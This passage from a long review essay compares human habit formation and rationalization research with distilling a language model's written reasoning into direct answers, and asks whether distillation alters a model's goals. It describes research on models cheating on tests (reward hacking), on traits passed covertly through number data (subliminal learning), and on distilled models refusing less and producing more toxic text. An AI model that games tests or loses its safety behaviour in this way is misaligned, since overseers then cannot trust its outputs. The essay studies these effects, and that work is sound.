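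Several researchers published replies. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, disputes how common rationalization is. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalization sometimes improves decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) warns that people who rationalize may delude themselves and then plan badly because their beliefs about the world are wrong.

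Altay and Mercier (2020) agree with Cushman that rationalization is a biological adaptation, but think it protects people's reputations. People don't have to believe the stories they tell for that purpose, but the stories can still affect what they do later, because others hold them to what they said. If Daniel once told his friends that he plays out of love for music, he may feel obliged to play when they start a string quartet and need a pianist.

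There is good evidence that people supply reasons for habitual behaviour. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood studied coffee drinking among 112 American students and willingness to help a stranger among 809 adults. The coffee drinkers estimated that tiredness influenced their coffee drinking about twice as much as habit did. When Mazar and Wood tracked them for a week, habit had as strong an influence as tiredness, according to the pair's 2022 article for CNN. In the helping study, people who didn't help blamed their mood and again overlooked habit. An incentive to be accurate did not remove the error.

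These studies support only the first half of Cushman's account. A student who wrongly thinks she drinks coffee because she is tired has made up a reason, but Mazar and Wood didn't test whether she then wants coffee more. She also says she drinks it to wake up, not that she wants it for its own sake.

### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

Researchers have written much more about the second half, in which people adopt the desire. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate household goods, choose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They rated the item they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. The usual explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, Leon Festinger's theory that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs, desires and actions conflict. Someone who has turned down a good toaster can ease that discomfort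 by deciding that it was worse than they had thought.

Researchers repeated this result for more than fifty years before Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that it would appear even if nobody's preferences ever changed. A simple version of their argument uses three fruits. Suppose that a monkey has a fixed order of preference among apple, banana and cherry, and that all six possible orders are equally likely. The monkey chooses apple over banana, which leaves three possible orders:

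- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

Cherry comes before banana in two of the three possible orderings, so we should expect the monkey to choose cherry over banana two times out of three even though its preferences have not changed. An earlier study of monkeys and children used 50% as the baseline instead, and took avoidance of the rejected item as a sign that choosing had changed what they liked.

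Ratings and rankings are imprecise, which raises the same problem. Someone who ranks one picture seventh and another ninth, and then chooses the ninth, probably liked it better than her ranking suggested. If she ranks the pictures again, the one she chooses will probably move up, even if she doesn't choose until after the second ranking.

Chen and Risen tested this with 80 students and 15 art prints. All the students ranked the prints twice and chose between the two that they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made their choice before the second ranking, in which the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking, but their prints had already moved apart by 1.75 places, which the later choice can't have caused. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

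Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, reproduced the statistical error in a computer simulation that kept every preference fixed. The simulated people still appeared to change their preferences, especially after difficult choices. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* describes the effect as robust and especially large when choices are difficult. This common finding is less informative because the statistical error alone can produce the same pattern.

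Some of the effect remains when researchers correct for the error. Izuma and Murayama combined four suitable studies, and *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) later combined 43. The later analysis found a *d* of 0.40, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For two separate groups, that means a random person who had made a choice would show more change than a random person from the comparison group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if choosing had no effect.

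Other experiments avoid the error by using choices that reveal nothing about what people like. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen too briefly to see, but the screen actually showed nonsense letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen. Johansson (2013) reports similar results from a study of *choice blindness*, in which experimenters secretly swap people's choices. Participants chose between photographs of faces. They later became more likely to choose faces they had originally rejected, and rated them as more attractive. Both results fit Bem's theory well, because people's preferences moved towards what they believed they had chosen.

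The effect disappeared when the options were clearer. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had people choose between lotteries for real money. In the first round, a target lottery was obviously better than the alternative for some people and obviously worse for others, so nearly everyone chose as the researchers intended. In the second round, participants chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither obviously better nor worse. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had chosen the targets before chose them an average of 6.05 times out of eight, and those who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times. People may not need to consult their past behaviour when they can see the odds and prizes. It may also be that higher ratings in the laboratory don't carry over to choices with money at stake.

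In another kind of dissonance experiment, people argue for something they oppose. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories. Some wrote arguments for an unpopular policy, such as higher tuition fees, and others wrote a neutral essay. Those who argued for the policy ended up less opposed to it than those who wrote the neutral essay, but stressing that they were free to refuse made no difference. Dissonance theory predicts that people will change their minds more when they feel free to refuse, because they can't then blame the experimenter. The participants who argued for the policy may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

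| Comparison | Evidence | *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and later liking, not corrected for the error | 18 studies in an older analysis | 0.61 (0.55 to 0.66) |
| Choice and later liking, corrected (Izuma and Murayama) | 4 studies | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.42) |
| Choice and later liking, corrected (Enisman and colleagues) | 43 studies, 2,191 people | 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49) |
| Arguing for a disliked policy or writing a neutral essay (Vaidis and colleagues) | 38 laboratories after exclusions | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.34) |
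| Arguing for it with more or less freedom to refuse (Vaidis and colleagues) | 38 laboratories after exclusions | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |

In *When replication fails*, Sleegers (2024) accepts that the result doesn't disprove dissonance theory, because no single study could. A reanalysis of the same data, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, found that attitude change did depend on how much choice people felt they had. But the experimenters hadn't randomly assigned how much choice people felt, so people may have felt freer because they were coming to favor the policy.

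Most of these experiments involve a single choice between two things. Daniel has sat down at the piano thousands of times, so small effects could add up. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* analyses a series of food choices and finds that later choices are best explained by each decision raising the value of the chosen item and lowering that of the other. But people choose less and less as a habit develops. Ruth doesn't reject another road each morning on her way to work, so she has nothing to justify to herself. Even a real change in liking can leave the final goal unchanged, since someone who comes to prefer Greece to Thailand still wants a good holiday.

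### What else happened while Daniel practised

Neither compilation nor caching includes a step that creates a new final goal. People can also have a strong habit without liking what it brings them, like the cinema-goers who ate stale popcorn.

But years of practice bring other things, any of which might change what a person wants. Daniel's father and then his teachers praised him, and later he made friends through music. He discovered pleasures in playing that he couldn't have had as a beginner. He also had time to think about why he played, and at some point he began to call himself a pianist. In an article published by the John Templeton Foundation, Wendy Wood says that most rewards that matter to adults feel good in themselves and also come partly from other people, through admiration or a sense of connection.

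Suppose Daniel has a sister, Clara, who practised for as many hours to please the same father. She became just as fluent but hasn't touched a piano since she left home. Suppose also that a retired neighbour took up the piano last month, plays terribly and thinks about little else. Both are invented, but most people will know someone like them. If such people exist, compiling a skill is neither necessary nor sufficient for wanting to use it for its own sake.

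Daniel himself might have several reasons for playing, and they predict different things:

| What keeps Daniel playing | What would happen if it were the only reason |
|---|---|
| A habit prompted by the piano in his living room | He wouldn't miss it in a house without one |
| Other people's approval | He would stop if nobody could ever know that he played |
| The calm it gives him | He would be equally happy with a walk that calmed him as much |
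| His idea of himself as a pianist | He would be content to be one without playing |
| Playing itself | He would still want to play in all of these situations |

This test applies the logic of outcome devaluation in lever-pressing experiments to a person's life, where it is much harder to carry out. Nobody can take away all of Daniel's other rewards one at a time, and he may be as wrong about his reasons as the students were about their coffee. But the evenings he spends playing alone are already evidence against approval as his motive. If he goes out of his way to find a piano when he travels, that is evidence against a habit that depends on his living room.

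Moore's objection to Mill suggests another test. Suppose Daniel could take a pill that would end his interest in music without changing how happy he is. If he wants music only for the pleasure it gives him, he has no reason to refuse. If he refuses because he would lose the music, he wants more from it than pleasure, and more than he wanted at seven.

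## Distilling an AI model's reasoning into its weights

Much else happened while Daniel practised, so it is hard to tell what compiling the skill did by itself. With a language model, developers can do something like compilation in isolation. The model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how likely each token is to come next. Models often answer hard questions better if they first write out their reasoning. Developers can then train the same model to give those answers straight away.

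### From written reasoning to a direct answer

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of this procedure and compared it with human automaticity. Its example is a driver who has to think about the route to work on the first day but not after many repetitions. The title uses psychological terms for fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

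One of their tasks is to join the last letters of a few words, such as "Edgar Bob". The procedure goes like this:

1. Researchers collect many questions of this kind. They don't need to know the answers.
2. The model answers each question several times by a slow method. Here, it first rewrites the question in more detail and then answers the rewritten version.
3. The researchers keep the answer that most of the attempts agree on, and discard the question if no answer has a majority.
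4. They delete everything the model wrote along the way, which leaves only the original question and the answer "rb".
5. They train the model on these pairs, adjusting its weights so that "rb" becomes more likely to follow the question immediately.

Developers also use the word "distillation" for training a model on complete reasoning traces, often from a larger model. That has a very different effect. If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the answer, training on the full trace raises this probability:

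> P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability of writing that reasoning, and the second is the probability of the answer given that reasoning. Training on full traces teaches the model to write better reasoning, but its answer can still depend on what it has written. Yu and colleagues instead raise P(y | x), the probability of the answer with no reasoning in between, and only this kind of training removes the intermediate steps.

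A small model trained on long reasoning traces also visibly writes out its reasoning. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that one such model writes over 70% less when the prompt leaves the space for reasoning empty.

### What distilled well and what didn't

Yu and colleagues tried four slow methods on the openly available model Llama-2-70B-chat. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the judging task, where they are percentages of agreement with human judges.

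| Task | Slow method | Direct answer | Slow method's score | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining last letters | Rewrite the question, then answer | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | Rewrite the question, then answer | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion in the question | Remove the opinion, then answer | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Judging which of two replies is better | List criteria, score each, combine | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
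| School maths problems | Reason step by step | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

When acting as a judge, the model needed about 2,100 tokens per decision with the slow method and four after distillation.

The distilled model reached 98%, although the method it copied scored only 44.5%. The majority-vote filter explains part of this, since the distilled model reached only 87.5% without it. As a control, the researchers filtered the model's direct answers in the same way and trained it on those. It then scored 69.5%, so more than half of the improvement on this task did not require distilling any reasoning. On the coin task, the same control left the model at 54.5%, slightly worse than before. The coin result is therefore better evidence that the benefit of reasoning had passed into the direct answers.

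Distillation failed completely on the maths problems. One likely reason is that the coin and letter tasks use the same procedure every time, whereas each maths problem needs its own series of steps, which are hard to infer from the final number alone. Also, only 57% of the training answers were correct. Yu and colleagues point out that people can't do some tasks without deliberate reasoning either.

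### Leaving out some of the steps

In the same year, Liu, Guo and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, tried a gentler approach. They trained models on full solutions labelled with the number of steps, then asked the models for solutions with one or two fewer steps. They kept the shortened solutions that still reached the right answer, mixed them with the full ones, and trained again. After five rounds, they trained a model on the mixture without instructions about length.

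One task was algebra with unfamiliar symbols, adapted from a study by Blessing and Anderson (the Anderson who developed ACT). At first, only 8% of the solutions with one step removed were correct, but these were enough to start the process, and the figure eventually passed 90%. On familiar problems, a version of Llama 2 went from an average of 3.2 steps per solution to 2.4 with almost no loss of accuracy. On harder problems with more variables, its accuracy rose from 86% to 91%.

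The models were less ready to shorten their solutions on the other two tasks, adding numbers and following directions. Liu and colleagues had to supply examples of shorter solutions, some made by merging neighbouring steps, much as composition does in Anderson's theory. On additions with more digits than in training, Llama 2's accuracy rose from almost 0% to only 14%.

### Removing every step, a little at a time

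In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues introduced a method that removes a model's written steps in stages until none are left. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, tested it on small models that kept running totals. In one version, the model reads a list of numbers from 0 to 2 and, after each number, writes the remainder when the total so far is divided by 3. For the list 2, 1, 2, 2, it writes 2, 0, 2, 1, and the final 1 is the answer. The model is then trained to write 0, 2, 1, then 2, 1, and finally just 1.

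Models trained only on final answers failed to learn the task. Those trained on every step learned it well, including for lists with unusual totals. Removing the steps in stages often produced models that answered ordinary lists perfectly without writing any steps but were much less reliable on unusual lists. In the training runs that Tsilivis and colleagues plot, accuracy on unusual lists fell as more steps were removed. They compare this to people who drive automatically and make more mistakes when conditions change.

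The decline could come from a shortcut in which the model adds up the whole list and takes one remainder at the end (2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7, which leaves 1). This is valid arithmetic, but random lists of 25 such numbers usually total about 25, so a model trained on them may never have learned the remainder for 45. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect something similar, and they found that making a model wider helped more than adding layers. If the model had moved each written step into its own layer, adding layers should have helped more.

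However, a network can still carry out compiled steps internally. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved this for a simplified network that has to decide whether an odd or even number of certain hidden switches are on. With 16 switches, the full solution combines them in pairs and writes 15 results. Their training schedule cuts these to 7, then 3, then only the answer, and each layer of the network takes over one round of pairing. Under Anderson's composition formula, a task shrinks at about the same rate when every neighbouring pair of steps merges. The proof relies on a design tailored to the task, so it shows that this can happen but not that it usually does.

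Which of the two a model learns can depend on how its training problems are arranged. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a small model to solve chains of sums without writing any steps. When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the model worked through them internally one after another. It solved all the five-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones, which were longer than any it had trained on. When the equations came in random order, it got only about 40% of five-step problems right, because it had learned to string the numbers together:

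- If a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, then c is 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, and the shortcut works.
- If b = 10 − a instead, then b is 2 and c is 6, but the shortcut gives 6 + 2 − 10 + 4 = 2.

GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, showed the same weakness when Lin and colleagues told it to answer directly. Its accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as more of the equations subtracted a variable. As in the experiments with rats and levers, researchers could tell the two methods apart only by changing the problem.

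### Recent models without written steps

Later methods have recovered much of the accuracy that Yu and colleagues lost on school maths. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *System-1.5 Reasoning* that their model came close to the accuracy of step-by-step training on the same set of problems, at more than 20 times the speed. The model still reasons in steps, but its reasoning is shorter, and it passes internal states from one step to the next instead of writing words.

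A stricter test allows the model a single token. For *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled about 11,000 questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, in fields from law to mathematics. They had the model Qwen3.8-27B reason about training questions and recorded the probability it then gave each option. They then trained it to give the same probabilities in the first token of its answer, without reasoning. Its score without reasoning rose from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 79.5% when it reasoned at length. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, with the average gap falling from 17 percentage points to 1.5.

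OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna scored highest, at 80.9%, with no reasoning requested. Current models can therefore do a great deal without written steps, at least when choosing between options. Long tasks are harder to do this way. When Duan and colleagues used Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions, to choose each action in simulated customer service, the typical conversation finished sooner, but fewer conversations succeeded because small mistakes accumulated.

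Models also still do better at difficult mathematics when they write out their reasoning. On problems from a competition for strong school pupils, Qwen3-8B solved 63% with its reasoning setting on and 24% with it off, according to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025). Even with the setting off, it wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem, so it was evidently still working some of them out in writing. Extra text can also help when it contains no reasoning. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that recent models do better at maths without written steps if the prompt repeats the problem or includes meaningless filler, which may give them more room for internal computation.

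### Matching the human and machine cases

Yu and colleagues' comparison with driving is a reasonable starting point, but it helps to break it into parts.

| | A person who practises | A model that developers distil |
|---|---|---|
| What gets compiled | Steps the person has often carried out, or answers they have often reached | Answers that the written reasoning led to |
| What selects it | Repetition and apparent success | A filter the researchers choose, such as a majority vote |
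| What drops out | Recalled facts, some subgoals, and pauses in which a check could interrupt | The whole written trace, including any checks in it |
| What can still override it | Slower reasoning, if the person notices the need and has time | Written reasoning, if someone turns it on and training hasn't damaged it |

On the first row, distillation looks more like Logan's theory than Anderson's, because the training data contain answers without the steps. But Logan's participants had to go back to counting when the letters changed, whereas a distilled model can often answer new questions of the same kind. The model has learned something more general than a list of answers, though sometimes only a shortcut.

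The selection is about as fallible as it is in ACT. A majority vote removes answers that vary between attempts, but not a mistake the model makes every time. Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter because they knew the correct answers.

Distillation can lose a check that never changed an answer in training. Suppose a model answers questions about medicine doses, and its written reasoning always checks whether the patient is a child. If every patient in the training questions is an adult, the check never changes an answer. Once the researchers delete the reasoning, the remaining questions and answers are the same as if the model had never checked. Training might preserve the check anyway, but nothing in the data favours keeping it. The factory worker in Anderson's lever example loses her check for the same reason.

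Deleting the text of a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the computation. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models whose deeper layers still encoded the missing steps after researchers had replaced the written ones with placeholders. It is therefore risky to infer from a short answer that a model skipped the reasoning, or from Ruth's silence that she did.

Whether a model can override a trained habit depends largely on whether the training also kept the slow method in use. Tsilivis and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of short and long solutions, and it could both answer directly and write out every step. Ruth can notice for herself that something is wrong and slow down, whereas a model set to answer at once usually depends on a user or developer to change the setting. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) describes an exception, in which further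 training on hard maths problems led a model set to answer directly to start writing out its reasoning again.

### Differences that affect what the human evidence is worth

Anderson expected compiled skills to stay consistent with a person's goals because each production rule includes the goal in its condition. Distillation instead makes small changes to many weights, most of which the model also uses for other things, and nothing in the procedure requires the answer to depend on a goal. Anderson's argument is therefore much less informative about models than about people, and it had gaps even for people.

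Other human evidence becomes more informative for the same reason. In distillation, the model finds an answer through written reasoning, and training then strengthens the answer without the reasons. Collins found a similar division of labour in people, as did Greenstreet and colleagues in mice. Outcome devaluation also applies to models, because it tests behaviour and requires no assumption about how a habit is stored.

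Some designs keep the fast route separate. Wang and colleagues freeze the model's original weights in the last stage of training and train added modules on the shortcuts. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) uses separate parts of the network for direct answers and for reasoning, on the grounds that the two modes interfere when they share weights. Findings about people who keep their old knowledge alongside a new habit probably apply better to these models than to ordinary distilled ones.

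In an ordinary model, deliberate reasoning runs on the same weights that distillation changes. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, show how much this can matter. They trained a small model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen the correct solutions, and then tested it with reasoning on:

| Training | Score on a maths competition | Words such as "wait" and "maybe" per 1,000 tokens |
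|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 10.3 |
| With the model's reasoning on | 33.9% | 7.9 |
| With the model's reasoning off | 42.2% | 11.1 |

The last row is closest to distillation into direct answers, and there the model's deliberate reasoning improved even though reasoning was switched off during training. The damage came from training the reasoning itself. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) found the same contrast in a larger model, which lost 8 to 11 percentage points on three competitions after training with reasoning on but largely kept its accuracy after training with it off. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), a model trained with reasoning on did worse on unfamiliar tests than it had before training. None of these experiments deleted the reasoning as Yu and colleagues did, so they show that the two modes affect each other but not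 what full compilation would do.

People seem more likely than models to keep a deliberate skill after it becomes automatic. Tenison and Anderson's participants could still calculate when they lost a shortcut, and Hardwick and colleagues' participants pressed the right key if they had enough time. These results are less informative about models, because distillation may also change a model's slow reasoning, so developers need to test that reasoning separately.

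The pace of learning also differs. Ruth compiled her driving over months of real journeys, and could notice a mistake while she still partly relied on instructions. A model normally does no real work with a half-compiled skill during training, so it has no near misses to learn from. Developers can test it between stages, but they would have caught the decline that Tsilivis and colleagues found only if they had thought to try lists with unusual totals. Human evidence is therefore less informative about how often errors get caught during compilation. It is still a good guide to which errors get through, since for both people and models these involve situations that never came up in practice.

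Liu and colleagues also mention that people skip steps to save time or effort, while models have no such motive unless training gives them one. Studies of when people and animals form habits, such as Bouton's work on predictable rewards, are therefore little help in predicting which steps a model will drop. That depends mostly on the training data and on what the researchers reward.

Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model written rules. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent turn records of past attempts into a short list of such rules. The rules gave GPT-5.4-mini between 55% and more than 100% of the benefit of reasoning on four sets of tasks. They are closer to declarative knowledge than to a compiled skill, since a person can read them and delete one that no longer serves its purpose.

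## Whether distillation changes what a model pursues

Nobody can read a model's goals from its weights the way a person can read a written rule and see its purpose. To find out whether distillation has changed those goals, developers have to look at what the model does, and they first need a definition of "goal" that applies to behaviour.

### What "goal" means for a model

Here, a model's *goal* is an outcome it consistently brings about across different situations. Suppose a booking assistant gets the cheapest ticket for both train and coach trips, on unfamiliar websites, and however the customer words the request. Getting the cheapest ticket is then one of its goals, whether or not anything inside the model resembles wanting.

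A missing ability can look like a missing goal, since an assistant that can't compare fares may buy expensive tickets even when it is trying to save money. To distinguish the two, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) first measures what a model can do on small parts of a task, then checks whether it uses those abilities on the whole task. By that measure, most of the models in the study were not fully goal-directed.

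Now suppose the developers distil the assistant on thousands of requests from people who wanted the cheapest ticket. The written reasoning compared fares and nearly always ended with the 6 a.m. train. The distilled assistant books that train straight away. The three kinds of apparent goal change would then look like this:

| | What the assistant does | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated means | It books the 6 a.m. train after the 9 a.m. train has become cheaper | Change the fares and keep the customer's wish |
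| Loss of goal control | It books the 6 a.m. train for someone who says that price doesn't matter and she needs to sleep | Keep the fares and change the customer's wish |
| Change of final goal | It gets people to travel early when nobody asked for that, and finds new ways to do so | Set new tasks in which the old answer isn't available and early travel gains the customer nothing |

An assistant that ignores the customer's wish will probably also ignore the new fares, so developers would need to run both tests to tell whether it is still pursuing the goal by an outdated method or the goal no longer guides what it does.

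Changing the customer's wish corresponds to outcome devaluation, because it makes the cheap ticket worthless without changing the rest of the request. The controls from the animal experiments also apply. The developers should give the same test to the model before distillation, since a model that never took wishes into account would fail for a different reason. They shouldn't correct the assistant during the test, and they should ask it what the customer wants. If it answers that she wants to sleep but still books the 6 a.m. train, it is behaving roughly like a rat that refuses the food but keeps pressing the lever.

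Researchers can also turn the written reasoning back on, a check with no exact equivalent in rats. If the assistant then books the later train, only its fast route has stopped depending on the goal. If it still books the early one, distillation has probably affected its slow reasoning too.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes related experiments on an agent working in a grid. Changing the grid without making the task harder didn't disrupt the agent's behaviour, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals did influence it. Changing the layout mainly affects how the agent can reach its destination. A devaluation test would instead keep the layout the same and make the destination not worth reaching.

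### The argument that distillation adds only ability

Anderson argued that compiled skills stay consistent with a person's goals, and a developer could argue something similar about distilled models. The argument needs four premises:

1. The answers come from reasoning that served the right goals.
2. Training on an answer passes on that answer and the ability to reach it, and nothing else.
3. Training on one kind of task leaves the model's behaviour on other kinds alone.
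4. The answers are enough to settle what the model will pursue in situations that never came up in training.

All four are plausible for a model that works through sums step by step and then learns to give the same totals directly. Each has failed in at least one experiment, though most of these experiments did not compile reasoning into direct answers.

### What number sequences can pass on

The assumption that an answer passes on nothing but itself has the strangest evidence against it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called *subliminal learning*, in which one model acquires a trait from another through data that never mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

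1. Researchers tell a model (the teacher) that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They throw out every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a fresh copy of the same model (the student) on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

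The student names cats more often than before, although it trained only on numbers. Similar transfer occurs through code and written reasoning.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how this can happen. As a model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers called *activations* from layer to layer. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts these activations in a fairly constant direction, v:

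> v = average of (activations when told to love cats − activations with a neutral instruction)

Adding v to an ordinary model's activations makes it talk about cats, and it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student can therefore get better at predicting the teacher's numbers by learning something close to v, which also makes the student talk about cats. When Blank and colleagues removed v from the teacher while it wrote its lists, almost none of the trait reached the student. When they reset the student's activations along the direction it had learned, more than half of its new preference disappeared. They could also predict which preferences wouldn't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the corresponding v produced no preference in the original model, and students didn't acquire one from the numbers either.

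Since v depends on how a particular model represents things, the effect should be weaker between different models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) tested two traits on every teacher-student pairing of three models, and each transfer between different models was weaker on average than transfer within the same model. This difference may not hold throughout training, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that same-model transfer can peak early and then decline, and that transfer between different models can become the stronger of the two.

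The effect also depends on how the researchers train the student. Both Nief's and Blank's groups mostly used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. The *rank* of the add-on limits how complicated a change it can make. In Nief and colleagues' wolf experiments, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, compared with 50.4% after training at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

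An even smaller change can switch the trait off. Models usually receive a short instruction at the start of a conversation, and Qwen's tells it that it is Qwen, from Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues varied this instruction between training and testing. At rank 32, the share of answers mentioning wolves was:

| Instruction during training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no instruction | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
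|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student that mentions wolves 95.7% of the time under one name and 0.7% under another has something more like a habit set off by a cue than a stable pattern across situations. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by switching on the add-on only while the model processed the word "Qwen".

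It is doubtful whether the student acquires a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the student mostly picks up the concept of cats, and that it makes little difference whether the teacher loves or hates them. When the researchers used a student trained on numbers to interpret prompts for an image generator, more cats appeared in the pictures. But a tendency to bring up cats is not much like the final goals that Daniel might have acquired at the piano.

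A teacher with the trait isn't necessary. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones. They estimated which of these would push a model away from naming elephants, say, as its favourite animal, and left those out of the training. Training on the rest changed the animal the model named. Their note is preliminary, but if the result holds up, the choice of data can produce such a shift without any distillation.

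Other experiments have transferred more than a topic. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher on a numerical task, then trained a student on the teacher's replies to unrelated requests, after filtering out anything containing digits. The student acquired some of the ability when it learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, but not when it learned from the teacher's text alone. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) did something similar with a teacher that misbehaves, and found that the teacher determines which way the student's behaviour moves and the data determine how far. Duan and colleagues also trained on probabilities, though only for a fixed set of options.

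These shifts required either a teacher that differed from the student in some trait or a deliberate choice of numbers, and none came from compiling reasoning. When developers distil a model's own reasoning, as Yu and colleagues did, teacher and student start out as the same model, so there may be no trait to pass on. The teacher would differ from the student if the developers gave the model a special instruction while it reasoned and removed the instruction before training.

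### Right answers from reasoning about cheating

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment of this kind. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score without doing the task properly. GPT-4o-mini had to write short programs and could see the tests for each one, including one that was always wrong. For instance, a test might give 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass that test only by treating those three numbers as a special case, which is cheating.

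The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They drew ten attempts at each problem, kept only honest solutions, checked many by hand, and ended up with 146. Then they trained the model on these solutions and the reasoning that led to them, but removed the instruction to cheat. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than before training. When they kept the instruction during training, the model cheated less than before training.

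The reasoning is the likely cause. The model mentioned the tests in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. On the problem about the smallest number, it wrote that it could build a workaround for the wrong test, and then wrote a correct program. Training reinforced the whole text, including the part about the workaround. This is evidence against both the premise that the answers came from reasoning that served the right goals and the premise that training passes on only the answer.

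Subliminal learning doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot. But every model cheated more after this training than after training with the instruction left in.

The post also reports that the model cheated nearly as much as one given ordinary training on only examples of cheating. A commenter fairly objected that the ordinary training kept the instruction to cheat, so the model trained that way may just have learned to follow instructions.

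The researchers kept the reasoning in the training data, whereas Yu and colleagues deleted theirs, so this effect should not be blamed on compilation. Several commenters suggested training on the programs alone, and two of them expected the effect to mostly vanish. The post's lead author agreed that the test would be valuable. If those two commenters are right, deleting the reasoning would remove most of the bad influence along with the steps.

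It is also unclear whether the model acquired a goal. It cheated more on one kind of programming problem and on a multiple-choice version of it. If passing tests by any means had become a goal, the model should also cheat in other ways, such as editing the tests when it can.

### Refusals after training on reasoning

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that models often refuse less after learning to reason about mathematics. Simple distillation of reasoning ability systematically weakened safety behaviour, both when models answered quickly and when they reasoned at length. By the test with the booking assistant, the fault isn't only in the fast route, because slow reasoning didn't restore the lost refusals.

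*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained ones. In its tests, the distilled models produced toxic text in response to 20.3% of harmless prompts, against 17.7% for the ordinary models. They stereotyped people considerably more. They refused only 8.2% of questions about events after their training data ended, where admitting ignorance would usually be better. They leaked less private information, though. Under one kind of attack, their leak rate was 49.7%, against 96.5% for the ordinary models.

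If distillation had given these models a general goal of pleasing the user or doing harm, they should also have become worse at protecting privacy. Instead, several separate behaviours seem to have changed in different directions.

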